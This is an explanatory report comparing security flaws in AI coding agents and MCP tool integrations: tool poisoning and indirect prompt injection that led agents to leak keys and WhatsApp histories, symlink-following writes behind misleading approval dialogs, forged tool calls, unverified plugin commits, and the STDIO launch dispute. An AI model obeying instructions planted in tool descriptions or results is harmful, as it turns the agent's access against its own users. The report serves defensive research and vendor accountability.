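# Classifying security flaws shared across vendors' AI agents and their tool integrations

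## What connects an AI agent to its tools, and where can it be attacked?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot are examples. Besides answering with text, as a chatbot does, an agent can run a command in a shell, change files in a code repository, send mail or query a database. Each ability comes from a tool integration, the software that lets the agent call an outside function. The integration includes everything from the tool's description to the code that runs it.

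Agents from different companies present tools to the model in much the same way, and many use the same protocol to reach the same outside services. A flaw in a shared component or design practice can therefore appear in several vendors' agents at once. Security researchers then have to determine which part failed to decide whether the flaws are separate bugs or one systemic class. Flaws in a systemic class have a single underlying cause, and fixing one product leaves the others exposed.

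### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the week's bug reports in a code repository and email the summary to a colleague. The program around the model, called the harness, first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives. The context contains the harness's standing instructions, the user's request and a list of available tools. Each entry in the list has a name, a plain-language description of what the tool does, and a schema that defines the arguments it takes.

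The model replies with a tool call, a structured message that names the tool for reading bug reports and gives the repository as its argument. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness checks the call first. It can confirm that the tool exists and that the arguments fit the schema, compare the call with the user's permission settings, and ask the user to approve it. Then it runs the code or passes the call to whoever hosts the tool. For example, Anthropic runs its web search tool on its own servers but leaves shell commands and text editing to the developer's application.

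When the bug reports come back, the harness adds them to the context and calls the model again. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes a flow in which the application sends back the tool definitions, the original prompt, the model's call and the output together. The model can now issue a second call, to the mail tool. The loop ends when the model answers in prose.

Untrusted data can enter at nearly all of these steps. A tool's author writes its description, and the model reads that description before any tool has run. The security firm Trail of Bits calls an attack through tool descriptions "line jumping". As its *Jumping the line* (2025) explains, a checkpoint does no good if the attack takes effect first, so checking tool calls does not protect against line jumping.

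Attackers can also use the results that tools return. Anyone may be able to file a bug report in a public repository, and when a tool returns that report, its text goes straight into the model's context. The model composes the arguments of later calls from everything it has read, so the attacker's text can end up in them. If a tool's code then pastes an argument into a shell command without checking it, the shell may execute part of it. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes open-source agents in which unchecked parameters let attackers run arbitrary commands. The fix is conventional and belongs in the tool's code, which should validate the argument and pass it as data instead of as command text.

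The approval step is supposed to catch what the other checks miss, but it works only if the user sees the whole call. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Desktop and the coding agent Cline displayed every parameter, but the user had to scroll sideways to read the long ones. People who approve dozens of calls a day rarely do this, so they can miss part of a call.

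### Hosts, clients and servers

Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Before MCP, connecting M applications to N tools could take M × N custom integrations (Li, Wu and colleagues, *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, 2026). Now each application and each tool needs to implement the protocol only once. By July 2026, MCP's software development kits had passed 400 million downloads a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). That figure counts downloads, not users, but it suggests that many products would share a flaw in this layer.

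MCP distinguishes hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application the user works in, such as Claude Desktop or Visual Studio Code, and it serves as the harness. A server is a program that offers tools. The host creates a separate client, a component that handles the connection, for each server. If Visual Studio Code connects to the server of Sentry, an error-tracking service, and to another server for local files, it runs two clients. Each client requests a list of tools from its server and later forwards the model's calls to it.

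Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers, and the host must enforce this. This separation applies to the connections but not to the model's context. The host combines the tools of all connected servers into one registry, as the Model Context Protocol documentation explains, and gives the model the entire list. An instruction in one server's tool description can therefore influence how the model uses another server's tools.

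A server can run locally or remotely, and the security risks differ. A local server usually communicates over STDIO (standard input and output). In the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, the client launches the server as a subprocess on the user's machine and exchanges messages with it over these streams. The server runs with the client's privileges, so anyone who controls the start command in the configuration file can run a program that can open the user's files. Model Context Protocol's *Security best practices* requires a client that offers one-click installation to show the exact command in full and get the user's explicit approval. It only recommends a sandbox, which would limit what the program can reach. The same guidance states that STDIO is not inherently vulnerable, but there is disagreement about how much the protocol's design is to blame.

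A remote server runs on its operator's machines, communicates over HTTP and typically serves many clients. It puts no code on the user's computer, but it has to establish who is calling. The NSA points out that authorization is optional in MCP, and many implementations leave out authentication.

The July 2026 version of the protocol abolished sessions, which remote servers had used to keep track of a task, and every request now carries its own version and capabilities. A server that needs to remember something, such as a shopping cart, can issue a handle that the model passes back as an argument, according to the release notes of Model Context Protocol (2026). This creates a new potential flaw, because if the server doesn't verify that the handle belongs to the caller, anyone who obtains or guesses it could act on someone else's cart.

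Besides MCP servers, plugins and skills can also extend an agent. ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI ran from 2023 to April 2024, gave the model a typed list of remote operations. The code stayed on the plugin maker's servers, and OpenAI reviewed each plugin before publication. A skill, a format Anthropic introduced in October 2025, is a folder with a file of written instructions and, optionally, scripts. The agent loads the skill when it seems relevant to the task.

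Skills and MCP servers differ in security because they give the model different things. A server offers typed operations with named parameters, while a skill offers prose for the agent to follow. Li and colleagues see no boundary between data and instructions in a skill. A malicious skill could reach more or less depending on where it runs. The same skill file runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's Claude API but with the user's full local privileges in Claude Code, unless the user turns on the isolation modes Anthropic has since added.

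### Instructions that arrive as data

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that this happens because the user's words and the attacker's words end up in a single sequence of tokens, and the model cannot reliably tell which source to obey. He distinguishes prompt injection, in which the user is the victim, from jailbreaking, in which the user tries to make the model misbehave.

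Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found ways to steal data by this method, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack, Microsoft Copilot and xAI's Grok. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. Those fixes protected users but did not stop the models from following a stranger's instructions, which is one reason to suspect that the separate bug reports share a cause.

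Tool poisoning is the same attack, except that the attacker places the instructions in a tool's description or other metadata. The security company Invariant Labs introduced the term in its *MCP Security Notification* (2025), after its researchers got Cursor to leak a user's private keys through a tool that supposedly added two numbers. Cursor asked the user for approval, but its dialog did not show the full arguments, so the keys never appeared on the screen.

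A week later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) extended the idea. The researchers connected an agent to a trusted server that could read and send the user's WhatsApp messages, and to a second server they controlled, which offered a tool for fetching a fact of the day. The tool's description was harmless on first launch, and the user approved it. On the second launch, their server changed the description to include hidden instructions about the trusted server's sending tool. When the user next asked the agent to send a message, the agent sent it to a number the researchers had chosen and included the chat history in its context.

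The fact-of-the-day tool never ran. A sandbox around the malicious server would not have stopped the attack, because the server only supplied a paragraph of text. WhatsApp's encryption did not help either, because the agent had legitimate access to the messages. Cursor asked for approval before sending, but its dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number and a short greeting, with the rest of the message out of sight to the right.

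Some of these flaws are simple to fix. Clients at the time did not tell users when a tool's description changed, but a client can store a fingerprint of the approved text and ask for approval again if the text no longer matches. It can also display arguments in full. It is harder to prevent a description from one server from controlling how a tool on another is used. Invariant Labs proposed limiting this with controls on the flow of data between servers.

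Two days later, the researchers added an experiment without the malicious server. They sent the user a WhatsApp message with hidden instructions, and the agent gave away the user's contacts after reading it. This attack took more effort than the poisoned description. The researchers suspected that models treat tool results as less authoritative than tool descriptions, but did not test this. Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, gave no success rates, so the demonstration shows that the attack worked but not how often it would.

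Other clients had weaknesses like Cursor's. Huang and colleagues tried four kinds of tool poisoning on seven MCP clients and found that five did no static validation of the descriptions they received. Six of the seven ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, but produced different outcomes, so the choice of client matters. Because the comparison held the model almost constant, it can't support the paper's further conclusion that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model.

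The agent in the WhatsApp case is a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The attacker had no access to the messages, so they used the agent's. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) guidance uses the term for a narrower problem. Some MCP servers connect clients to another company's service, using one fixed ID for all clients. If that service has stored the user's earlier consent, it may skip the consent screen for a new client that belongs to an attacker. The guidance requires these servers to record consent separately for each client and check that record before forwarding a request.

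That check fixes the flaw because the server can look up which client is asking, whereas an agent has no record of where each sentence in its context came from. Two flaws can therefore both be called "confused deputy" but have different causes and differ in how fixable they are.

Willison warns against any agent that combines what he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of sending data out. Checking for these three can reveal dangerous combinations in advance. The second WhatsApp experiment shows that a single server can supply all three: the chats are private, strangers can write to the user, and the agent can send messages. Willison found the same combination in GitHub's official MCP server, which could read issues filed by outsiders, open private repositories and publish their contents in a pull request.

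The trifecta results from how an agent is configured, so it can arise even when each tool works as intended. When users combine tools themselves, no single vendor can fix it, and Willison sees no safe option for those users except avoiding the combination. His warning is about data theft, but an agent with shell access and no way to send anything out could still delete a project by following instructions on a web page.

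### Weakness, vulnerability, technique and risk

The NSA's list of real-world MCP security issues includes both the WhatsApp demonstration and CVE-2025-49596, a flaw in a program for testing MCP servers that let attackers run code on the tester's machine. The maintainers fixed that flaw in version 0.14.1, but no software release removes tool poisoning, the technique used in the WhatsApp demonstration. Reports on agent security often list such different problems together, and four terms help distinguish them.

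| Term | What it refers to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | A general type of flaw | Building a shell command from unchecked input |
| Vulnerability | A specific exploitable flaw in a specific product | CVE-2025-49596 in MCP Inspector |
| Attack technique | A method that may work against many products | Tool poisoning |
| Risk | How likely an attack is in a given deployment, and how much harm it would do | A law firm's agent leaking client messages |

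Three systems cover parts of this table. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a catalogue that gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability its own number, and its rules for assigning numbers matter a great deal when many products share a flaw. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a catalogue of weakness types, such as CWE-78, command injection into an operating system shell. CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates the severity of a single vulnerability from 0 to 10.

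WhatsApp MCP Server illustrates the difference between a vulnerability and a technique. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-46555*, versions before 0.2.1 accepted requests from other software on the same machine without authentication and did not restrict which files a request could attach. Another process running under the user's account could therefore send messages in the user's name and read private files. Version 0.2.1 fixes this vulnerability, but it would not stop the technique of poisoning a description on another server. In that attack, the WhatsApp server receives a well-formed request from the user's own agent and carries it out correctly.

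Flaws in a tool's code and flaws in an agent's behavior also call for different evidence. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing the AI Agent* that the code behind an MCP tool has ordinary flaws such as command injection, which an auditor can look for in the source. Finding out whether an agent will obey instructions hidden in a document requires running the agent and testing it.

Researchers do not always use these terms consistently. Invariant Labs announced tool poisoning as "a critical vulnerability in the Model Context Protocol", which puts the fault in the protocol. Huang and colleagues place it entirely in client applications that pass descriptions to the model without validating them. Willison's explanation points to the model itself. All three describe the same technique, but each implies that a different party should fix it.

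## Which security flaws have appeared in several vendors' agents at once?

Between July and September 2026, security researchers published four sets of findings that each covered agent software from at least three vendors. In each of three sets, named GhostApproval, CoreBreak and Plugin4Shell, the affected products lacked much the same check. The fourth, from Novee Security, covered flaws that were in the same layer of rival products but had unrelated causes. All four sets concern the ordinary software around the model. A separate dispute over how MCP launches local servers through STDIO concerns the design of the protocol itself.

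### GhostApproval and files that point elsewhere

A symbolic link is a file that points to another file, which can be anywhere on the disk. When a program writes to the link, the operating system normally changes the file it points to. Programs have mishandled these links since the early days of Unix, and the CWE catalogue lists following them without checking where they lead as CWE-61.

Developers expect a coding assistant to change only the files in the project folder, or to ask before touching anything else. The harness therefore has to check where a write will land. *GhostApproval*, published by the cloud security company Wiz on 8 July 2026, names six assistants that did not check this before writing: Amazon Q Developer, Anthropic's Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Google's Antigravity, and Cognition's Windsurf. A malicious repository could make each of them access files outside the project.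 Some of those files control who can log in to the machine, so an attacker could take it over.

The six products failed at different points. Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity asked the user to approve the edit, but the dialog named the link and not the file behind it. Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf changed the file first and asked afterwards, so their buttons could only undo the damage. Augment did not ask at all. It also read files outside the project, and in one test it displayed credentials from such a file in the chat. (Wiz had planted fake ones.)

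Wiz classifies approval dialogs that hide the real destination of a write as CWE-451, a user interface that misrepresents critical information. Cursor's dialog had also hidden the important part of a tool call in Invariant Labs' earlier WhatsApp demonstration. In Wiz's tests of Claude Code, the model recognised in its reasoning that the supposed project file was a link to a settings file, but the dialog asked only about the project file. The models in Amazon Q Developer and Augment also recognised this, but the write still went ahead.

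A more capable model would therefore not have solved the problem. The harness produces the dialog, and it can get the real path from the operating system without involving the model. Wiz recommends that the harness do this before showing any prompt and warn the user when the real path lies outside the project. It should also write nothing to disk until the user has agreed.

OpenAI's Codex CLI also followed symbolic links out of the folder it was supposed to stay in, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). That flaw received the number CVE-2025-55345 in August 2025, six months before Wiz began its tests. Codex was not among Wiz's six agents, so at least seven coding agents have had the weakness.

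Wiz sent its reports between 12 February and 5 March. Google deployed a fix for Antigravity on 22 May and was still considering whether to issue a CVE number when Wiz published. AWS fixed Amazon Q Developer on 27 May and later assigned CVE-2026-12958. The fix is in version 1.69.0 of its language server, a background program that updates itself unless network settings prevent it. Cursor published CVE-2026-50549 on 5 June and fixed the flaw in version 3.0. Augment acknowledged the report in February, while Cognition took almost four months to acknowledge the one about Windsurf. Wiz lists both fixes as in progress, though neither company had sent it further updates.

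Anthropic rejected the report the day after receiving it. It told Wiz that the scenario "falls outside our current threat model", meaning the set of attacks that Claude Code is supposed to withstand. It reasoned that the user consents twice, first by confirming at the start of a session that they trust the directory, and then by approving the edit.

Wiz objects that consent requires accurate information. This is a good answer to Anthropic's point that the user approved the change, since a user who approves a change to one file has not agreed to a change to another. Anthropic's point about trust is harder to dismiss, because the user did say that they trusted the directory. But developers would then have to search every downloaded repository for misleading links before letting an agent into it, which is a lot to expect.

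Wiz found that Claude Code versions from 2.1.173 onward give the warning it wanted, resolving symbolic links and alerting the user before writing to sensitive files. It is unclear when this began. Anthropic told Wiz on 7 July that the warning had shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report, as a result of an internal review. Yet Wiz lists version 2.1.42, a later release, as affected. Perhaps the early warning did not cover the case Wiz tested, but neither company's statement confirms this. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers* gives a third date, around the time Wiz revealed its findings. It also reports no evidence that anyone has exploited the flaw in the wild.

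Wiz supports its position by saying that the majority of vendors treated the behaviour as a vulnerability and fixed it, but its own table shows that three of the six did. One of the three is Google, which owns Wiz, as SecurityWeek notes. Wiz also sells a sensor that detects this kind of attack. These interests give little reason to doubt the technical findings, because AWS and Cursor also fixed the flaw and assigned CVE numbers to it. There is more reason for caution about Wiz's remark that Google "engaged constructively".

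### Plugin4Shell and pinned plugins

In GhostApproval, a file name led to the wrong file. On 17 September 2026, Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman of the security company AIR disclosed a similar flaw, Plugin4Shell, in which an identifier led to the wrong code.

Coding agents install plugins from marketplaces, which are catalogues that list where to find each plugin's code. The code is often in a Git repository, whose owner can change it after a reviewer has approved it. A marketplace can guard against this by pinning the plugin to one commit, a snapshot of the code with its own 40-character identifier. The agent is then supposed to install only that snapshot.

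AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested a plugin's pinned commit from Git but never verified that they had received it. An attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could supply different code, and the pin would still look intact. That code would run with all the access of the employee using the agent.

AIR describes the vulnerability as a single mistake that every major lab made. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* distinguishes two mechanisms. In Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, Git may select a branch (a named line of development) instead of the intended commit if the branch's name looks like a commit's identifier. Gemini CLI fetched the right commit but switched to it through a temporary reference, which could also point to something else.

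One check would have stopped both. After loading the code, the agent should look up which commit is in its working folder and abort if it is not the pinned one. Constantin (2026) reports in *Plugin4Shell* that the fix takes one line of code.

AIR calls the flaw "zero-click" because the wrong code could arrive without the user doing anything when the marketplace moved a pin to a newer commit. Claude Code and Codex update installed plugins in the background by default, and each update repeated the unverified step.

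The attacker still needs control of a repository. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) mentions plugin authors who turn malicious, stolen maintainer accounts, and repositories that change hands. AIR argues from its own earlier research that this is realistic. A malicious skill it built reached more than 26,000 agents, and it reports takeovers of 925 skills in use on 134,000 agents. AIR has an interest in the problem, and its figures describe the spread of skills. They make the first half of the attack plausible but are not evidence that anyone has used Plugin4Shell.

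The repository also has to be on a host that allows branch names that look like full commit identifiers. Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers allow them, but GitHub does not. AIR and GitHub disagree about how this affects Copilot. ilSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports GitHub's response that its platform blocks such names for both branches and tags. AIR replies that Copilot also supports repositories hosted elsewhere.

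Both statements can be true. GitHub's rule protects Copilot users whose plugins all come from GitHub, probably a large group, but not a company that keeps its plugins on its own server. The passage of GitHub's documentation that Digital Matters cites describes a pinned install as immune to branch moves, without distinguishing between these cases. On a host without GitHub's rule, that assurance is false unless Copilot verifies what it has loaded. Microsoft, which makes Copilot, had shipped no fix when AIR published, and Digital Matters found no sign of one in the changelog on 27 September.

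A marketplace could rely on GitHub's protection by listing only plugins hosted on GitHub. AIR calls this a partial remedy because it would exclude hosts that the agents officially support and leave Gemini CLI's variant of the flaw unfixed.

AIR had reported the flaw to the other vendors in June, a month after finding it. Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.179, released on 16 June, and confirmed the fix to AIR the next day. The release notes list nine changes but not this fix, so users who relied on them would have had no reason to update quickly. OpenAI's changelog for Codex 0.146.0 does include an entry about verifying plugin checkouts, and AIR confirmed on 12 August that the fix worked.

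Google told AIR on 4 August that it had deprecated Gemini CLI and would not patch it, which leaves existing installations exposed. Google directs users to Antigravity, which has no plugin pinning of this kind. Switching removes the flaw, but also the assurance that pinning was meant to give, unless Antigravity provides it another way. Digital Matters found no CVE number for Plugin4Shell and no advisory from any of the four vendors.

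AIR sells products in this area and says that customers of its Air Marketplace and Air Filter were not affected. Since it also argues that no marketplace can fully close the gap, the filter presumably provides some of the protection. The vendors' fixes support AIR's account of the flaw, but only AIR's own statement supports the claim about its products.

### CoreBreak and tool calls that no model made

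A harness is supposed to run a tool because the model has asked for it. At Black Hat USA in August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, co-founders of Stealth, presented flaws in software from AWS, Google and Vercel. The software acted on data formatted as a tool call, or as permission for one, without checking that the model had requested the tool. The Hacker News (2026), which questioned both researchers by email, reports that the model never ran in several of the attack paths.

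CoreBreak therefore differs from indirect prompt injection, which fails if the model ignores the attacker's text. System prompts, content filters and training the model to refuse harmful requests can make an injection less likely to succeed, but they don't affect a tool call that bypasses the model.

The AWS flaw was in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a managed service for running agents. Its InvokeHarness interface did not check whether a tool call in the conversation came from the model or from the authenticated user sending the request, so it could directly run a tool call that the user had supplied. AWS says the flaw, CVE-2026-18830, affected the service before 31 July 2026. The service now rejects user-supplied tool calls, and customers do not need to do anything.

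Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) for Python lets developers require a person's confirmation before a sensitive tool runs. Before version 2.5.0, ADK did not compare the confirmation with the original request, so someone able to alter the session's history could forge an approval. Google's fix for the flaw (CVE-2026-18236), released on 16 July, checks that the tool belongs to the agent and requires confirmation, and that its name and arguments match the original call.

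The same release fixed a second flaw, in a mode for resuming interrupted sessions. The kit had accepted tool calls inside messages attributed to the user, and it now rejects them. This flaw has no CVE number. According to the researchers, Google issued one for the forged approvals because they affected the default configuration, whereas the resumable mode is a newer option that developers have to turn on.

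Vercel's software connects coding agents in a sandbox to tools on the host machine. Two of its packages, one for Codex and one for OpenCode, decided whether to trust a program in the sandbox by looking for an approved file path in its command line. Other code in the sandbox could pass that check, so a malicious dependency, for example, might have reached the host's tools for looking up secrets or deploying software. Vercel published fixes for CVE-2026-64650 (Codex) and CVE-2026-64651 (OpenCode) on 10 July. The packages now require a single-use authorization that matches a tool call the model has made.

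trackr.live's *CoreBreak* sums up the three cases as "Different inputs, one missing check". The inputs matter a good deal for the danger, though. An attacker needed valid credentials for the AWS service, but had to influence session events in Google's case and already have code running in a Linux sandbox in Vercel's. In all three, the attacker could do only what the agent's tools allowed, so an agent without sensitive tools offered little to gain. The advisories do not address whether anyone used the flaws before the fixes. Ingber and Ivgi sent working demonstrations to the vendors but have not released them.

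On 10 June, Vercel merged a fix for a separate flaw that let a client forge approval for a tool, and it credited Anthropic's security team and Claude. Ingber and Ivgi attribute the find to Anthropic's Mythos model. The discovery suggests that flaws of this kind were not hard to find for those who looked. Vercel has since added an option to sign approvals cryptographically so that its software can recognise forged ones.

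One path remained open through Strands, AWS's open-source Python software for agents. The researchers say that AWS built AgentCore's harness on Strands, which has a comparable shortcut. If the latest message contains a tool call, Strands skips the model and runs the tool. The Hacker News confirmed that the code was still there on 5 August. A contributor had warned about the shortcut in April and proposed removing it, but the project closed the proposal on 19 June without adopting it.

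AWS told the researchers that this behaviour is the customer's responsibility under its shared-responsibility model, in which AWS secures its services and customers secure what they build with them. It left the code unchanged but updated its documentation on trusted message history. There, AWS now explains that whoever writes such a message chooses the tool and its arguments, and tells developers to build the history from their own application's records. AWS has issued no separate CVE number or patch notice for Strands.

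This position has some merit, because whether an application built on Strands is vulnerable depends on whether it lets untrusted people submit structured messages or alter stored ones, and only its developer knows that. But AWS did not rely on documentation to protect its own service. Strands also has a narrower path, just above the shortcut in the code, that resumes an interrupted tool call from a message the agent itself stored. Resuming work evidently does not always require trusting the last message, although other features may depend on the broader shortcut. Until AWS changes the shortcut, every team that uses Strands has to read the warning and write the check itself.

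### Novee's findings and the limits of resemblance

Novee Security presented its research at the same conference. Mynavi News, a Japanese outlet, relays coverage of five flaws, three in Claude Code and one each in Gemini CLI and Codex. The vendors fixed all five before Novee published.

On the surface, these findings resemble GhostApproval. The agents come from three competing companies, each flaw is in the harness, and each lets an attacker get around a safeguard against risky actions. The researchers also found that attackers could abuse some commands in the agents' default settings, which many organisations use in automated workflows. These workflows may run with no developer watching to notice something odd.

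The causes and effects differ, however. In Codex, a mistake in the rules for marking files read-only left AGENTS.md writable. This file contains the agent's standing instructions, so an attacker who altered it could influence everything the agent did afterwards. In Gemini CLI, an attacker could steal a GitHub token, a credential for acting on repositories, from the parent process. The token might have given access to Gemini CLI's main repository, and tampered code could have spread from there to organisations that use the tool. The Gemini CLI flaw received the maximum CVSS score of 10.0.

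The three Claude Code flaws let an attacker run code, read arbitrary files or steal API keys and GitHub tokens. One of the three, CVE-2026-54316, was harder to exploit because the attacker also had to abuse an external service.

Correcting the read-only rules in Codex would not have helped protect Gemini CLI's token, but a developer who had read about the Plugin4Shell fix in Codex could have added the same check to Copilot. The two disclosures differ in this practical way even though both name rival coding agents and involve the harness. Whether GhostApproval, CoreBreak and Plugin4Shell each count as a true class still depends on how closely the causes have to match.

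Google also responded differently to two flaws in Gemini CLI. It had fixed Novee's flaw by early August, at about the time it told AIR that it would not fix Plugin4Shell.

### Fixes and refusals

Vendors that declined to change their code usually pointed to a check that someone else could make. Anthropic pointed to the user's decision to trust a directory, AWS to the developer's control over message history, and GitHub to a naming rule on its own platform. Only GitHub's rule works without any effort from the people it protects, but it doesn't apply outside GitHub. Google declined to change Gemini CLI and offered a replacement product instead of a check.

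| Disclosure | What the software failed to check | Products fixed | Refusals and open cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GhostApproval (Wiz, July) | Where a write would land, and whether the user had approved that file beforehand | Amazon Q Developer (CVE-2026-12958), Cursor (CVE-2026-50549), Antigravity | Anthropic rejected the report, but Claude Code now warns users; Augment and Windsurf had announced no fix by 8 July |
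| CoreBreak (Stealth, August) | Whether the model had made a tool call, or a person had really approved it | Amazon Bedrock AgentCore (CVE-2026-18830), Google's ADK for Python (CVE-2026-18236 for one of two flaws), Vercel's packages for Codex and OpenCode (CVE-2026-64650 and CVE-2026-64651) | AWS kept the Strands shortcut and documented the risk |
| Novee's findings (August) | No common check; separate failures in each harness | Claude Code (CVE-2026-54316 for one of three flaws), Gemini CLI, Codex | None |
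| Plugin4Shell (AIR, September) | Whether the installed code was the pinned commit | Claude Code 2.1.179, Codex 0.146.0 | Copilot had no known fix by 27 September; Google will not patch Gemini CLI |

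## Is the Model Context Protocol itself at fault?

In April 2026, the company OX Security announced a flaw that it said every developer inherits from MCP's official development kits. The kits are code libraries that implement the protocol, so developers don't have to write the message exchange themselves. The kits can start a local server with any command an application gives them, and OX had found products that let outsiders choose the command. Anthropic replied that the kits work as designed.

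If OX is right, one change to the kits would do more than dozens of separate patches. Other critics focus on the specification, the document that defines which messages clients and servers exchange. A gap in it could affect even software that uses none of the official code.

### How a kit starts a local server

To launch a local server over STDIO, the developer gives the kit a command and its arguments, such as the Python interpreter and the name of the server's file. The kit has the operating system run the command, sends the first MCP message and waits for an answer. If the program is not an MCP server, the kit reports an error, but only after the program has run.

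This is harmless when the developer writes a fixed command into the code. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes the danger that arises when a product fills in the command with outside text, such as an entry in a web form for adding servers. Whoever controls that text can run programs on the machine that hosts the product. OX complains that the kits neither restrict the command nor warn the developer.

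Unlike ordinary command injection, this attack doesn't need a shell. Code quoted by the security firm Cantina shows that the TypeScript SDK starts the program with the shell turned off. Stripping special characters from the input therefore achieves little, because the field is meant to name a program.

OX's announcement names the Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust kits. The flyingpenguin blog post *Ox Security Report*, which relays a longer OX report, extends the finding to all ten official kits, including Go, C# and PHP. Two popular libraries, LangChain's MCP adapter and FastMCP, pass the command on unchanged.

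### Where outsiders could choose the command

OX made more than 30 disclosures to individual projects. Its announcement lists ten affected products with CVE numbers, though it gives two of them, Bisheng and Jaaz, the same number. Three of the ten (LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT) had patches at the time.

Several products exposed the command through a web interface. LangFlow, a framework owned by IBM, let anyone who could reach the interface configure a local server without logging in. Its developers meant it for local use, but OX found 915 copies on the public internet. OX reported the flaw on 11 January, and the maintainers first acknowledged it directly on 18 March. Letta AI, a platform for building agents, offered only remote connections in its interface, but its backend also accepted local connections from logged-in users, which a check on the backend would have prevented.

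Flowise's developers had seen the danger and permitted only certain commands. OX got around this restriction by using arguments that made one of the permitted programs run other commands. A list of approved programs offers little protection unless it also restricts their arguments.

In the coding tool Windsurf, the agent could edit the file that lists its MCP servers. Instructions hidden in web content could make the agent add a server, which Windsurf then started without asking the user. OX calls this "zero-click", although its own account begins with a user copying a prompt from a malicious website. OX also calls Cursor a zero-click case in the announcement's summary, but says in the Q&A that only Windsurf qualified. Either editor could prevent this by showing the user the exact change to the file and waiting for approval.

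OX also submitted a malicious test server to 11 MCP marketplaces, and nine accepted it. This finding has less to do with the kits, because a user who installs a malicious server has chosen to run it, and the same can happen with any unvetted software catalogue.

### 150 million downloads and 200,000 instances

OX Security says the flaw reaches more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. flyingpenguin cites download counts from the longer report of 73 million for MCP's Python kit, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP. These add up to 152 million, so they are probably the source of OX's download figure. Because LiteLLM and FastMCP depend on the kit, one installation may count twice. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* adds that automated builds and mirrors inflate download counts, and treats OX's total as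 an unverified estimate.

OX found 7,374 servers using Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet. *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that the researchers extrapolated the total number of instances from that count. The result is about 27 times the count, and OX's announcement does not explain the multiplier. flyingpenguin describes the 7,374 servers as confirmed vulnerable, but the announcement describes them only as publicly accessible.

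Neither figure counts the places where an outsider can reach the start command. OX ran commands on six production platforms, which is good evidence that the mistake occurs in real products. How often it occurs elsewhere is unknown.

### An unsafe default or an ordinary function?

OX's best argument is that many teams independently connected untrusted input to the same function, and one team that tried to filter the input got it wrong. A developer who adds a form for "MCP server settings" may not realise that it amounts to a remote command line, and the kit includes no warning about this. It seems reasonable to ask the function's maintainers to make the mistake harder to make.

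OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. In its reply, which flyingpenguin reproduces from OX's report, Anthropic called the behaviour "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and said it believed "this design does represent a secure default". OX says Anthropic also holds developers responsible for sanitising the input. Anthropic did not change the code, but added a sentence to its security documentation advising caution with STDIO adapters.

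The short reply leaves out some of the arguments for this position. The vendor blog Penligent points out that a client has to start some process to talk to a local server, and argues that the danger lies in who chooses the command. The kit cannot distinguish a developer's command from a stranger's, because it receives the same text either way. Programming languages have long offered functions that start any program, and people don't generally consider those functions vulnerabilities in themselves.

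Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* takes a similar view. It says that a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", and that the STDIO transport is not a sandbox. It therefore treats denial-of-service attacks between a client and its local server as out of scope unless they also work remotely or break out of a sandbox. This reasoning applies to a server that someone has already decided to run. The summary of the policy does not discuss the case OX raised, in which an outsider makes that decision.

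Other makers gave OX similar answers. LangChain said that application authors must validate untrusted input, FastMCP did not consider the behaviour a vulnerability, and Cursor noted that users have to accept changes to the configuration file. Google called the behaviour a known issue in Gemini CLI and planned no fix in the near term. flyingpenguin, whose author promotes his own security gateway, counts these and Anthropic's reply as five identical answers, but Google conceded a bit more than the others by calling the behaviour an issue rather than saying it was by design.

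OX had proposed four changes:

- The kits would start only servers declared in a manifest, a file that fixes the command in advance.
- They would block high-risk programs by default.
- Developers would have to set a "dangerous mode" flag before using a command that varies.
- Marketplaces would require manifests signed by a verified developer.

A manifest rule or a list of permitted commands in the kits would not instantly protect every downstream project, although OX says it would. Projects would first have to upgrade to the new kit, and some would have to rewrite features that let users add servers. A command list is also a weak control, as the Flowise case shows, because many legitimate servers start through general-purpose programs such as the Python interpreter, which can run almost anything once permitted. A manifest is stronger, provided that an agent cannot rewrite it the way Windsurf's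 agent could rewrite Windsurf's configuration.

The flag would stop the fewest attacks, but it would be the easiest to add and would address the complaint that developers get no warning. Anthropic explained why a kit must be able to start programs, but not why it should do so silently when the command comes from a variable. OX has the better case on this narrower point, even though the kits are not exploitable on their own.

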